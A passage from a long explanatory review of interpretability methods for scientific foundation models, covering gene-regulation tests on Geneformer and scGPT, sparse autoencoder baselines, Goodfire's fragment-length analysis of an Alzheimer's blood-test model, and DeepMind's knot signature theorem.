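The variance result is more damaging than the tie with correlation because variance is a property of a single gene. It ranks genes the same way whichever gene was silenced, so it cannot contain any information about which gene controls which. It can still score well because some genes change after many different knockdowns. If 100 high-variance genes responded to almost any knockdown and 1,900 low-variance genes to almost none, ranking the high-variance genes first would give nearly perfect results every time. Statistical tests also detect changes most easily in variable and highly active genes.

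A weaker score can still add information that a stronger one lacks, so Kendiukhov tested whether attention or correlation improved predictions based on the three single-gene properties. A simple classifier trained on those properties alone, using 559,720 pairs of a silenced gene and a possible target, reached an AUROC of 0.895 on silenced genes left out of training. Adding attention changed this by −0.0004, and adding correlation by −0.002. Results were much the same with more flexible classifiers and in harder tests that also held out the target genes.

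In another test, Kendiukhov matched each gene that changed with five unchanged genes with similar variance, average activity and detection rates. Attention still ranked the changed genes slightly higher, with an AUROC of 0.609, but adding it to the single-gene properties again did not improve prediction.

### Disabling the "regulatory" heads

A few heads might contain regulatory information that averaging hides. Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well each recovered the pairs in TRRUST, a database of transcription factors and their known target genes. Kendiukhov then disabled the highest-ranked heads and recalculated the AUROC for knockdown effects.

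| Heads disabled | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 | 0.704 |
| Top 10 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 chosen at random | 0.697 |

In this comparison, only the random heads caused a statistically significant drop, and Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones. But the drop was only 0.007, and there may be a simpler explanation.

The starting AUROC of 0.704 is the score for layer 13, so Kendiukhov apparently measured the edges in that layer. Information passes through the layers in order, so disabling a head in a later layer cannot affect attention in layer 13. The heads that best recover TRRUST tend to be in late layers, while the random heads come from all layers. The "regulatory" heads may have seemed unimportant because many of them came after layer 13.

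Two other results fit this explanation. Disabling every head in layer 14 did not change the AUROC at all. Disabling the top heads changed the model's final output 23 times as much as disabling the same number of random heads, which would be surprising if the top heads were unimportant.

Kendiukhov (2026) repeated the experiment on scGPT in *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, a revised, peer-reviewed version published in July. This time the outcome was how well the model's attention recovered the TRRUST pairs, starting from AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.80.

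| Tissue | Drop after disabling the top 20 heads | Average drop after disabling 20 random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Immune | 0.039 | 0.063 |
| Kidney | 0.046 | 0.077 |
| Brain | 0.101 | 0.067 |

Disabling the top-ranked heads in scGPT did cause harm, but about as much as disabling random heads, given how much the random results varied. This supports the more modest claim that any regulatory information scGPT may have is not concentrated in those heads.

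### An advantage in retinal cells

Attention and correlation did not tie in every experiment. In K562 experiments that raised gene activity instead of lowering it, attention scored 0.55 and correlation 0.65. In RPE1, a line of human retinal cells, attention did clearly better, scoring 0.748 against correlation's 0.658 over 1,251 silenced genes. Kendiukhov checked whether RPE1's longer list of candidate genes could explain this lead, but the lead grew when the list was cut to 2,000 genes, the length used for K562.

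The same controls as before do not support the conclusion that Geneformer had learned about regulation beyond simple correlation, though a researcher who had tested only retinal cells might have drawn it.

| | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention edges | 0.704 | 0.748 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of the target gene alone | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three single-gene properties together | 0.895 | 0.942 |
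| Change from adding attention | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |
| Attention on matched genes | 0.609 | 0.568 |

On the matched RPE1 genes, correlation scored 0.561, and attention's lead over it shrank from 0.090 to 0.007. Attention apparently beat correlation because it reflected the properties of single genes more closely. This can happen if some genes receive high weights from nearly every other gene, because the edges to those genes are then high whichever gene was silenced.

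### Known targets and changed genes

In the February version, Kendiukhov acknowledged that no positive control had shown the analysis could detect regulatory information if it was there. For the July version, he simulated cells with 20 transcription factors and known targets. In these cells, adding pairwise scores raised the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52, and shuffling the list of targets brought the gain close to zero.

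This rules out a simple fault in the analysis. But the simulation was an easy case because Kendiukhov gave all genes the same variance, so single-gene properties were of little use and almost any pairwise information would help. In the real data, those properties already gave 0.895, and a weak regulatory signal could be lost.

The July version also separates two questions that the February version had treated as one: whether attention identifies a gene's direct targets, and whether it predicts which genes change after that gene is knocked down. Attention could do the first without the second, because a knockdown's effects can spread to genes that aren't direct targets, and a direct target may hardly change if other genes compensate. For nine transcription factors with enough known targets, Geneformer's layer-13 attention ranked those targets above other genes with an average AUROC of 0.654,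 and the ranking was better than chance for all nine.

That is some evidence of regulatory information, but the test on known targets needs the same control for single-gene properties. In a separate K562 analysis, Kendiukhov removed the part of each score that these properties could predict. Attention's AUROC for TRRUST pairs fell from 0.66 to 0.54, while correlation's fell only from 0.63 to 0.62. Removing the correlation between the two genes left 97 percent of attention's signal. Attention in these models seems to reflect which genes are active and variable more than which genes vary together, so even the February title's claim that attention captures co-expression may be too strong.

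### Sparse autoencoders

Attention weights describe how information moves between genes. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for examining the representation itself, the 1,152 numbers that this version of Geneformer computes for each gene in a cell at each layer. Each number is hard to interpret on its own because it may contribute to many unrelated patterns. One explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more patterns than it has numbers by giving each pattern its own direction and using only a few directions at a time.

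The autoencoder tries to recover those directions. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, used a type called TopK:

h = W_enc(x − μ) + b

z = h with all but its k largest entries set to 0

x̂ = W_dec z + μ

Here x is the representation and μ is its average over the training data. The encoder, W_enc and b, turns x into a longer list h, in this case of 4,608 numbers, and z keeps only the 32 largest. The decoder, W_dec, uses these to compute x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction.

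A small example shows why keeping few entries matters. Suppose the representation is (3, 4), μ and b are zero, and there are three possible directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, h is (3, 4, 5). With k = 1, only the 5 is kept, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds (3, 4) exactly. Either of the other directions alone would leave a squared error of at least 9. If many representations lie along (0.6, 0.8), training will therefore favour that direction.

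### An atlas of features

Kendiukhov trained one autoencoder for each layer of Geneformer and scGPT, which produced 82,525 working features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. Kendiukhov based each feature's description on the 20 genes on which it was most active, and counted the feature as annotated if those genes overlapped significantly with a known pathway or another gene set in one of five databases. One feature in Geneformer's first layer, for example, was most active on genes involved in cell division.

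Between 45 and 59 percent of the features in each Geneformer layer matched something known, and between 29 and 34 percent in each scGPT layer. To test for regulation, Kendiukhov silenced no new genes but compared existing K562 knockdown cells with untreated ones. Of 100 knockdowns, 92 changed at least one feature. For 48 transcription factors with targets in TRRUST, the question was whether the genes behind the changed features included those targets more often than expected. They did for only three, or 6.2 percent. (The percentage refers to transcription factors, not features.)

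Retraining the autoencoder on cells from several tissues raised the number to five of 48, or 10.4 percent. None of the five were among the original three. With a 5 percent false-positive rate, 48 tests would produce 2.4 successes on average by chance, so some or all of these results could be due to chance.

Kendiukhov concludes that the model contains organised biological knowledge but little about regulation, and that the retrained autoencoder shows that the model is the bottleneck. The second conclusion is too strong, because the test is weak and could miss regulatory information that is present. Each knockdown had only 20 cells and changed an average of 2.5 features, which gives about 50 genes to compare with an incomplete database.

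The positive results also lack a comparison. Kendiukhov reports that 99.8 percent of Geneformer's features are "invisible" to singular value decomposition, an older method related to PCA. A feature counted as invisible if its cosine similarity with each of the method's 50 main axes was below 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. But two random directions in 1,152 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03, so almost all random features would be invisible too.

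A test that ablated single features has a similar weakness. Kendiukhov set 50 well-annotated Geneformer features to zero, one at a time, and found that the median effect on the annotated genes was 2.36 times the effect on other genes. However, each feature's annotation came from the genes on which it was most active. Setting a feature to zero has no direct effect where it is already zero, so even a meaningless feature could have its largest effect on its annotated genes. In scGPT the median ratio was 0.98, or no difference, though Kendiukhov had to run that test with the activity of every gene set to the same value.

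### Autoencoders with random parts

A random baseline shows how high such scores can get with little or no learning. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built two kinds of test. The first used artificial representations built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them for each example, with some directions appearing far more often than others. They trained four autoencoder designs and counted a direction as recovered if its cosine similarity with a learned direction was above 0.8.

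All four designs reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, almost all of which were common. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the features are the right ones. TopK, the design used in Kendiukhov's atlas, recovered 43 percent. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent and the other three recovered almost none.

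The second test used real language models, where nobody knows the true features. Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, whereas the tests of saliency maps had randomised the weights of the model itself. The table gives results for one design on one layer of the language model Gemma 2.

| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder kept near its random start | Encoder fixed at random |
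|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 | About 30% of features above 0.7 |
| Predicting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The interpretability score measures how accurately a language model, given a feature's description, predicts which texts activate that feature. Guessing would score 0.5. The small difference between 0.87 and 0.90 suggests that a high score is poor evidence of a well-trained autoencoder.

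But the autoencoder that scored 0.87 was far from random. Its encoder, which determines what activates each feature, was free to learn. Its decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values, but they could still move a good way toward a true feature. For example, if r is the starting direction and f is a true feature at right angles to it, the direction 0.8r + 0.6f is allowed and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f. Freezing the encoder is a stricter control for interpretability, and the trained autoencoder had a much clearer lead over that control.

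The results do not show that the features in Kendiukhov's atlas are meaningless. Korznikov and colleagues did not test biological models, and they describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of the method. TopK was the best design in the known-answer test, but on Gemma 2 its partly random versions again came close to the trained one.

The results show that the annotation rate of 45 to 59 percent needs a baseline. If Geneformer places genes with related functions close together, even a random direction may be most active on a group of related genes. An autoencoder with a fixed random encoder might then have, say, 40 percent of its features annotated. That would still be evidence that Geneformer's representation is biologically organised, but not that the trained autoencoder had found the units Geneformer computes with. The synthetic test is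 also a reason to be cautious about negative results, because an autoencoder that recovers mostly common directions could miss a regulatory pattern that occurs in few cells.

*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) describes using features that a trained encoder extracts from a language model to match corresponding symbols in different sources, such as libraries of formal mathematics. The results were much worse with a random encoder of the same size and about the same average number of active features. The control was imperfect, since 11 percent of the random features were never active in a sample of the data.

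Biological features can also be scored against known answers. *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (Schuster, 2024) tried this with simulated data, where the variables an autoencoder should recover are known. Using real DNA, *LAMBDA* tested a feature of the model Evo 2 that earlier work had linked to prophages, stretches of viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. The feature marked prophages cleanly in some genomes but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others. A detector based on it scored 0.636, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while a neural network classifier using Evo 2 scored 0.680.

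### Three controls for one finding

GATA1 was one of the five transcription factors with a specific response in the retrained atlas. A biologist could apply three controls to that result to check whether Geneformer had learned what GATA1 regulates.

The trivial baseline would be a set of other genes with variance, average activity and detection rate similar to those of the feature's top genes. If these matched genes include as many GATA1 targets as the top genes do, or change as often when GATA1 is silenced, the feature adds no information beyond those three simple properties.

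For the random baseline, the biologist would train several autoencoders with fixed random encoders and count how many of their features respond to GATA1 equally well. Each autoencoder has 4,608 features, so a match with a one in a thousand chance per feature would occur about 4.6 times on average. Repeating the analysis on a Geneformer with random weights would instead test whether the match depends on the model's training.

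The ablation would disable the feature and measure how Geneformer's final predictions for GATA1's targets change. These changes should be compared with those for other genes on which the feature is equally active, since disabling a feature tends to affect its top genes most, whether or not GATA1 regulates them. Disabling other features of similar strength would show whether this one matters more than most.

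A feature that passed all three would still be only a candidate, because TRRUST and the K562 knockdowns were already used in selecting it. The biologist would need new evidence, such as an experiment that silences GATA1 in another type of blood cell and tests whether the feature's top genes change more than their matched counterparts.

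## Fragment length in an Alzheimer's blood test

Once researchers know which signal a model uses, they can measure it directly and test it on new people without the model. The company Prima Mente trained a model to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA in the blood, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, examined how the model did it. According to Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026), the model relied mostly on the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers then built a much simpler classifier from fragment lengths and tested it on 25 people from another cohort.

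### DNA fragments and the Pleiades model

When cells die, pieces of their DNA enter the bloodstream. This cell-free DNA is mostly short because cells wind their DNA around spools of protein, and enzymes cut the exposed stretches between spools more easily than the wound ones. As *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* (2026) explains, about 147 base pairs (pairs of DNA letters) wrap around each spool, and a linker protein stabilises about 20 more. The most common fragment length in blood plasma is therefore about 167 base pairs. Fragments from tumours are generally shorter, and researchers already use fragment length to look for cancer.

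Methylation is the attachment of a chemical tag, a methyl group, to the DNA letter C. It helps control which genes are active. Its pattern differs between cell types, so the tags on a fragment can indicate which type of cell it came from. If neurons are dying, for example, more fragments with the methylation pattern of neurons may appear in the blood. Earlier attempts to detect Alzheimer's from cell-free DNA had mostly used methylation.

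Prima Mente's model is called Pleiades. In *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (2025), Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues describe three versions, the largest with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 1.9 trillion tokens, each standing for a DNA letter or a methyl group. They first trained it to predict the next token, as a language model does, and then to reconstruct sequences.

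To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente used blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's, and the patients and controls were similar in age and sex. The company kept only fragments from regions of the genome where methylation differs between relevant cell types. A second network combined the Pleiades embeddings of the fragments from each region, then combined the regions into one embedding per person and predicted the diagnosis from it.

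### Nine features tied to length

Goodfire first trained probes on the last layer of Pleiades. The probes accurately recovered a single fragment's methylation and length from its embedding, but they recovered less about its place in the genome. The classifier therefore had access to both methylation and length, although it might have used only one of them.

To find out which signal the diagnosis depended on, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradients to score each feature's influence on the classifier. Nine features accounted for most of the classification performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

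Each of the nine features may cover a different range of fragment lengths, in which case they would not be nine separate findings. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief scientist Tom McGrath explains that a model may represent a quantity as a curve, and that each autoencoder feature responds to only one stretch of it. For example, a feature for "about five" responds most strongly at five and more weakly at four and six.

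A feature that correlates with length may also correlate with something else, such as the type of cell the fragment came from. Disabling the nine features and re-scoring the classifier would show how much it depends on them. Goodfire's customer story *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* mentions disabling the main signals to study weaker ones, but gives no results. Goodfire also reports no comparison with a partly random autoencoder.

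### A curve with special lengths

Goodfire then used PCA to reduce the embeddings to three dimensions. As fragment length increased, the embeddings moved along a U-shaped curve. Goodfire measured how sharply the curve bent at each length. The lengths that stood out included 147 base pairs, the length of DNA wrapped around the spool, and 167, which also includes the linker DNA. Goodfire suggests that the model uses extra capacity for these lengths.

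Goodfire describes this result inconsistently. It reports in the results section that the curvature was lowest around 167 base pairs, but describes peaks at both 147 and 167 in the discussion.

Either result would be weak evidence about Alzheimer's. Fragments of about 167 base pairs are the most common in plasma, so training on cell-free DNA could give Pleiades a more detailed representation of lengths near 167 even if none of the blood came from Alzheimer's patients. Flattening can also change how a curve bends, just as a coil seen from its end looks like a circle. The curve was still useful for choosing the size ranges in the researchers' simple classifier.

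### Eleven measurements out of 2,478

The simple classifier is an example of revalidation, since it attempts the original task using only the finding. Goodfire calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions, including the mean, the median and the share of fragments in certain size ranges. This gave 2,478 candidate features, one of which might be the share of very short fragments in a particular region.

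The researchers chose among the candidates by bootstrapping, which means drawing 81 people at random from the original 81, with repeats allowed. Each draw contains about 51 different people on average. They repeated the selection on 100 draws and kept the 11 features that were selected at least 90 times. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, combined these features into one prediction. Measures of fragments shorter than the 147 base pairs around a spool were over-represented among the 11 features. Goodfire takes this as support for the idea that abnormally short fragments accompany the disease.

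With so many candidates and so few people, some features will separate patients from controls by luck. Suppose that all 2,478 features were useless and unrelated to one another, and that the cohort had 40 patients and 41 controls. Their AUROCs would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.065. The best 11 would each score at least about 0.68, if features that are lower in patients count the same as features that are higher. A weighted sum of those 11 could score above 0.9 on the same 81 people but would do no better than guessing on anyone else.

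Real features overlap, so there are fewer independent chances of getting a high score by luck. Even so, a high score on the 81 people would be very weak evidence.

Bootstrapping gives only partial protection against chance findings, because every draw comes from the same people. If 30 of the 40 patients happen to have short fragments in some region, and only 12 of the 41 controls do, most draws will show a similar difference. Bootstrapping removes features that depend on a few unusual people, but it can't detect a coincidental difference across the whole cohort. The second cohort was a stronger test because its data weren't used to select the features.

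### The test on 25 people

The 25 people came from the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing (OPTIMA). They differed from the first cohort mainly in age and in how doctors diagnosed them, and possibly in how staff collected and sequenced their blood.

If 12 of the 25 had Alzheimer's and 13 did not, there are 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of a patient and a control. The last column of the table converts each AUROC into the number of these pairs that the classifier ranked correctly.

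| Features used | AUROC | 95% interval | Correct pairs out of 156 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 | 122 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 | 86 |
| Cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 | 84 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 | 131 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 | 129 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 | 131 |

For fragment length, the interval runs from about 87 correct pairs to 148, and guessing would give 78. It is wide because the 156 pairs come from only 25 people. Each patient belongs to 13 pairs, so moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 13/156, or 0.083. Adding methylation and cell type to length raised the AUROC by less than that, from 0.78 to 0.84, so this is weak evidence that they add anything.

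The evidence that fragment length predicts better than guessing is stronger. With these group sizes, a classifier that guessed at random would score 0.78 or more only about 1 percent of the time. Trying several classifiers on the same 25 people makes a high score by chance somewhat more likely, but the result is still a good reason to test fragment length on more people.

Goodfire also claims that fragment length generalises better than methylation. The difference in AUROC was 0.23, and the two intervals overlap from 0.56 to 0.79. Two classifiers can differ in performance even when their intervals overlap, so the difference needs its own interval. A rough calculation that treats the two AUROCs as independent gives −0.09 to 0.55, which includes zero. Because both classifiers scored the same people, a paired comparison might give a narrower interval, but Goodfire does not report one.

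The low methylation score also applies only to the features that Goodfire built, such as average methylation in each region. *Native Methylation Sequencing for Detection and Monitoring of Alzheimer’s Disease* (2026) describes a different approach, which uses methylation to trace fragments to six types of neural cell. The paper applies it to 219 plasma samples from patients with Alzheimer's, Parkinson's or ALS and from controls, and reports a significant result for DNA from neurons in the cortex.

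A larger cohort could settle much of this. With 150 patients and 150 controls, the confidence interval around an AUROC of 0.78 would extend roughly 0.05 in each direction, according to a standard formula.

Decoding Bio's newsletter *BioByte 146* gives the original model, Pleiades, an AUROC of 0.82 for Alzheimer's. The simple classifier may therefore recover most of Pleiades' performance, although a similar score does not prove that the two use the same information.

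### The result on Parkinson's disease

Goodfire also tested its final classifier on a Parkinson's dataset, where it scored 0.51 (interval 0.41 to 0.62). The signal may be specific to Alzheimer's, as the researchers suggest, but the classifier would also score about 0.5 if it failed on the new dataset for another reason, such as the laboratory having prepared the blood differently. Adding blood from Alzheimer's patients prepared in the same way would help distinguish the two explanations, because a working classifier should still pick out those patients.

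Testing the signal against one other disease is also not enough to show that it is specific to Alzheimer's. Fragment length changes in cancer, and *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* (Cui, Du and colleagues, 2020) studied it in 48 people with stroke and 20 healthy people. An older patient with memory problems may have had cancer or a stroke.

### Blood handling and sequencing

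Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may predict Alzheimer's either because it tracks the disease or because it correlates with a confounder. Blood handling is an obvious candidate for a confounder, as stains and scanners were for tissue slides.

Markus, Contente-Cuomo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis*, extracted DNA from one pool of plasma with seven commercial kits. The amount of DNA and the fragment sizes varied widely between kits. Across 219 clinical samples, the median share of DNA in short fragments was 91.1 percent in promptly processed plasma and 82.5 percent in archived plasma. The share was probably lower in archived plasma because blood cells burst before the plasma was separated, releasing long pieces of DNA. This contamination may matter less for some kinds of sequencing, which leave out intact DNA.

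Careful handling can prevent much of the problem. Markus and colleagues studied blood from 23 healthy volunteers and found no significant difference in fragment size between ordinary tubes processed within an hour and preservative tubes kept for one or three days. *Effects of Collection and Processing Procedures on Plasma Circulating Cell-Free DNA* (2018) reports that DNA levels rose gradually in ordinary tubes the longer processing was delayed, but stayed stable in preservative tubes.

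Freezing can affect the fragments that Goodfire's classifier gives more weight to. *Decoding Glioblastoma Through Liquid Biopsy* (2026), a review, warns that repeated freezing and thawing degrades fragments shorter than 150 base pairs. The test samples were probably old, since OPTIMA began in 1988 and its last participant visits were in March 2015.

Old blood could create a false difference only if staff had treated samples from patients and controls differently, for instance if other studies had used the patients' samples more often and thawed them more times. The result in a second cohort is evidence against an artefact peculiar to the first, but both cohorts came from Oxford, so they may have shared some procedures.

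Sequencing is another possible source of error. Laboratories often read methylation by treating DNA with either bisulfite, a harsh chemical, or gentler enzymes. *Comparison of enzymatic and bisulfite-based methods for sequencing-based cell-free DNA methylation profiling* (2026) reports substantial DNA damage from bisulfite. *Use of Enzymatically Converted Cell-Free DNA (cfDNA) Data* (2024) found that enzymes preserved the original fragment lengths better than bisulfite did.

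The effect may be small in practice. In *Multimodal analysis of methylomics and fragmentomics in plasma cell-free DNA* (2023), length profiles measured with and without bisulfite correlated strongly in all 12 samples tested. Goodfire says the sequencing of the Pleiades data preserved methylation but does not name the method.

### What ranking within each person corrects

To reduce such effects, Goodfire replaced the measurements with ranks. For each person and each measure, the researchers ordered the 354 regions from lowest to highest and used each region's position in that order. Ranking removes any error that leaves the order of the regions unchanged. For example, if the average fragment lengths in three regions are 160, 165 and 170 base pairs, and one laboratory's method adds 5 to each, the ranks are still 1, 2 and 3.

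It does not remove an error that affects some regions more than others. Imagine that half of the fragments in region A are 130 base pairs long and half are 170, for an average of 150, while every fragment in region B is 155 long. If thawing destroys all the shorter fragments in A, its average rises to 170 and goes from below B's to above it.

Ranking also hides uniform differences in fragment length. If Alzheimer's shortened every fragment by five base pairs, patients and controls would have the same ranks, and the classifier would miss the difference. A good score therefore means that fragments in certain regions are unusually short or long compared with other regions in the same person. Pleiades receives the whole fragment, so it could have used overall length, including any differences caused by blood handling. The explanation of Pleiades could be correct, and the simple classifier could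 work, even if the two models rely on different patterns.

A direct check would be to split each person's blood into several tubes, process the tubes differently and see whether the predictions change. Processing samples from patients and controls together, without telling the laboratory which are which, would guard against differences in how the two groups' samples are handled.

### Commercial interest and later tests

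Both companies benefit from a positive result. Prima Mente is a customer of Goodfire, and Goodfire presents the work in its customer story as a step towards approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire advertises the work as the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The Cognitive Revolution reports that Goodfire had recently raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

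The research post is more cautious. Its listed limitations are the small cohort from one university, the wide intervals and the possible confounders, and it says that laboratory experiments would be needed to establish a biological mechanism. On the podcast, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, called the work an early pilot study that needs more cohorts.

The word "novel" in the title also needs qualifying. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (2025), a review from four months earlier, had already discussed fragment patterns in neurodegenerative disease. Goodfire claims only that nobody had systematically applied them to Alzheimer's.

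Goodfire says in its customer story that experimental validation is under way and promises a publication. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test on a larger cohort. The abstract of *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, a 2026 conference paper on Pleiades, mentions tasks with cell-free DNA but no Alzheimer's result. The trade publication GEN reports that the SANDBOX clinical study is using Pleiades at 15 sites in the UK. It also reports an 89 percent success rate for detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, rising to 97 percent with protein markers added. These figures are for the full model, not the 11 length features.

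A test based on fragment length would also have to compete with protein tests. Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer’s* (2026) reports that the FDA has cleared four blood tests for the disease, all since May 2025. One of them, PrecivityAD2, detects the amyloid plaques associated with Alzheimer's with more than 90 percent accuracy, according to WashU's *FDA clears blood test to aid evaluation for Alzheimer’s disease* (2026). That figure isn't directly comparable with Goodfire's AUROC of 0.78, because accuracy and AUROC are different measures and a person can have plaques without an Alzheimer's diagnosis. A more useful study would measure proteins and fragment lengths in the same patients and test whether the lengths improve the prediction.

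## A knot theorem and an antibiotic class: explanations confirmed from outside the model

Goodfire's fragment-length classifier still needs a larger test, but two earlier studies used explanations of neural networks to reach results that no longer depend on the networks. One result is a theorem about knots, and the other is a pair of compounds that act against drug-resistant bacteria.

### The signature and the geometry of a knot

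The knot study, *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021), was a collaboration between the AI company DeepMind and mathematicians at Oxford and Sydney. In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, like a knotted string with its ends glued together. An invariant is a quantity that stays the same however someone moves the loop without cutting it.

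The signature is an invariant that is always an even number. To calculate it, a mathematician takes a two-sided surface whose edge is the knot, records in a matrix how loops on the surface wind around one another, and subtracts the number of negative eigenvalues of the matrix from the number of positive ones.

Other invariants describe the space around the knot. For most knots, this space has exactly one natural curved geometry, called hyperbolic, so its volume and other measurements depend only on the knot. Three of these measurements describe a tube around the knot. Cutting the tube's surface open and laying it flat gives a parallelogram. One side, the longitude, runs once along the knot and has length λ. The other, the meridian, runs once around the tube. If the longitude is horizontal, the meridian goes a units across and b units up.

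These two kinds of invariant come from different branches of mathematics, and nobody knew of a connection between the signature and hyperbolic geometry.

### From a dozen measurements to one

Davies and colleagues computed invariants for about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and about a million larger random ones. A network trained to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric invariants was right for 78 percent of new knots, compared with a baseline of 25 percent. When it was wrong, it was off by 2, the smallest possible error.

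They then used gradient attribution, scoring each invariant xᵢ by the average absolute value of ∂L/∂xᵢ over the dataset, where L is the network's error on one knot. The three measurements of the parallelogram, λ, a and b, scored highest.

Next, they trained a new network on those three measurements alone, and it did as well as the original. This validated the attribution again, since the new network would have done worse if the gradients had picked out irrelevant invariants. The result shows that the three measurements are enough for the prediction, at least for knots like those in the data. As in the two-gene example, it does not show which inputs the first network used.

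The mathematicians combined the three measurements into a single quantity, the natural slope:

slope = λa / (a² + b²)

The slope measures how far the parallelogram leans away from a rectangle. A rectangle has a = 0, so its slope is 0. The signature is roughly half the slope. The two knots in the table come from *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021), which gives the full proof.

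| Knot | λ | a | b | Slope | Half the slope | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6₁ (the stevedore knot) | 3.93 | 0.72 | 1.02 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 12a52 | 27.72 | −1.28 | 0.51 | −18.61 | −9.30 | −8 |

Rounding half the slope to the nearest even number gives 0 for the first knot, which is correct, and −10 for the second, which is off by 2.

A linear model given only the slope also reached 78 percent. After that, the attribution was no longer needed, because anyone can calculate a knot's slope and plot it against the signature without a network.

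The ranking of the three measurements is not stable, but their exact order did not matter much. *KAN* (2024), which introduced a new type of network, repeated the analysis with 17 invariants and found that the signature depended mostly on a, whereas it describes the original study as pointing mostly to b. Both results are compatible with the formula for the slope, because the relative effects of a and b vary between knots. For the stevedore knot, a small change in b moves the slope almost three times as much as the same change in a, while for 12a52, a has slightly more effect than b. Either one can therefore have the larger average effect, depending on which knots are in the dataset and how the researchers scaled the inputs.

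### A conjecture that failed and a theorem that replaced it

The first conjecture was that, for some constants c₁ and c₂, every hyperbolic knot satisfies

|2σ − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

where σ is the signature. Several large datasets supported it. Davies and colleagues then built about 36,000 unusual knots from braids, specifically to look for exceptions, and found counterexamples.

A finite list of knots can't refute the conjecture, because its constants are unspecified and larger ones would cover every knot on the list. Davies, Juhász and colleagues therefore constructed an infinite family by taking three strands of a knot that run in the same direction and twisting them together q full times. For large q, the slope changes by about −9q and the signature by about −4q. Twice the signature changes by about −8q, so the gap between it and the slope grows by about q. The volume stays below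 a fixed limit however large q gets, so no choice of constants makes the conjecture true.

Heavy twisting also creates a very short loop in the space around the knot. The injectivity radius detects this, since it is roughly half the length of the shortest loop outside the tube that cannot shrink to a point. Adding it gave a statement that the mathematicians could prove. For some constant c, every hyperbolic knot satisfies

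|2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

The proof uses a surface whose edge is the knot. An older formula gives the signature as half of a whole number that describes how the surface meets the knot, plus a correction no larger than the surface's complexity. Davies, Juhász and colleagues show that one can always choose a surface for which the whole number is the even number closest to the slope. They then bound the surface's complexity by dividing the space around the knot into tetrahedra. The number of tetrahedra is at most a constant times the volume divided by the cube of the injectivity radius. The proof does not use the network or the dataset.

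The theorem guarantees that a constant c exists but does not give its size. The largest value the researchers needed among the knots they computed was about 0.234, and they suggest that 0.3 may be enough for all knots. That estimate still depends on the computed data. If c had to be much larger, the theorem would still be true but would give little information about ordinary knots.

According to Davies and colleagues, the injectivity radius was one of the next highest-scoring invariants in the attribution. But the network without it had been equally accurate, so there was no reason to think from the test scores that it was needed. It matters for heavily twisted knots, which are rare in a random sample. The researchers warn that findings from a network hold only for the distribution of examples it was trained on.

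### How much did the network contribute?

DeepMind (2021) wrote that its attribution techniques had guided Marc Lackenby, one of the Oxford mathematicians, "to discover a new quantity", the natural slope. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021) considers the network's role much smaller.

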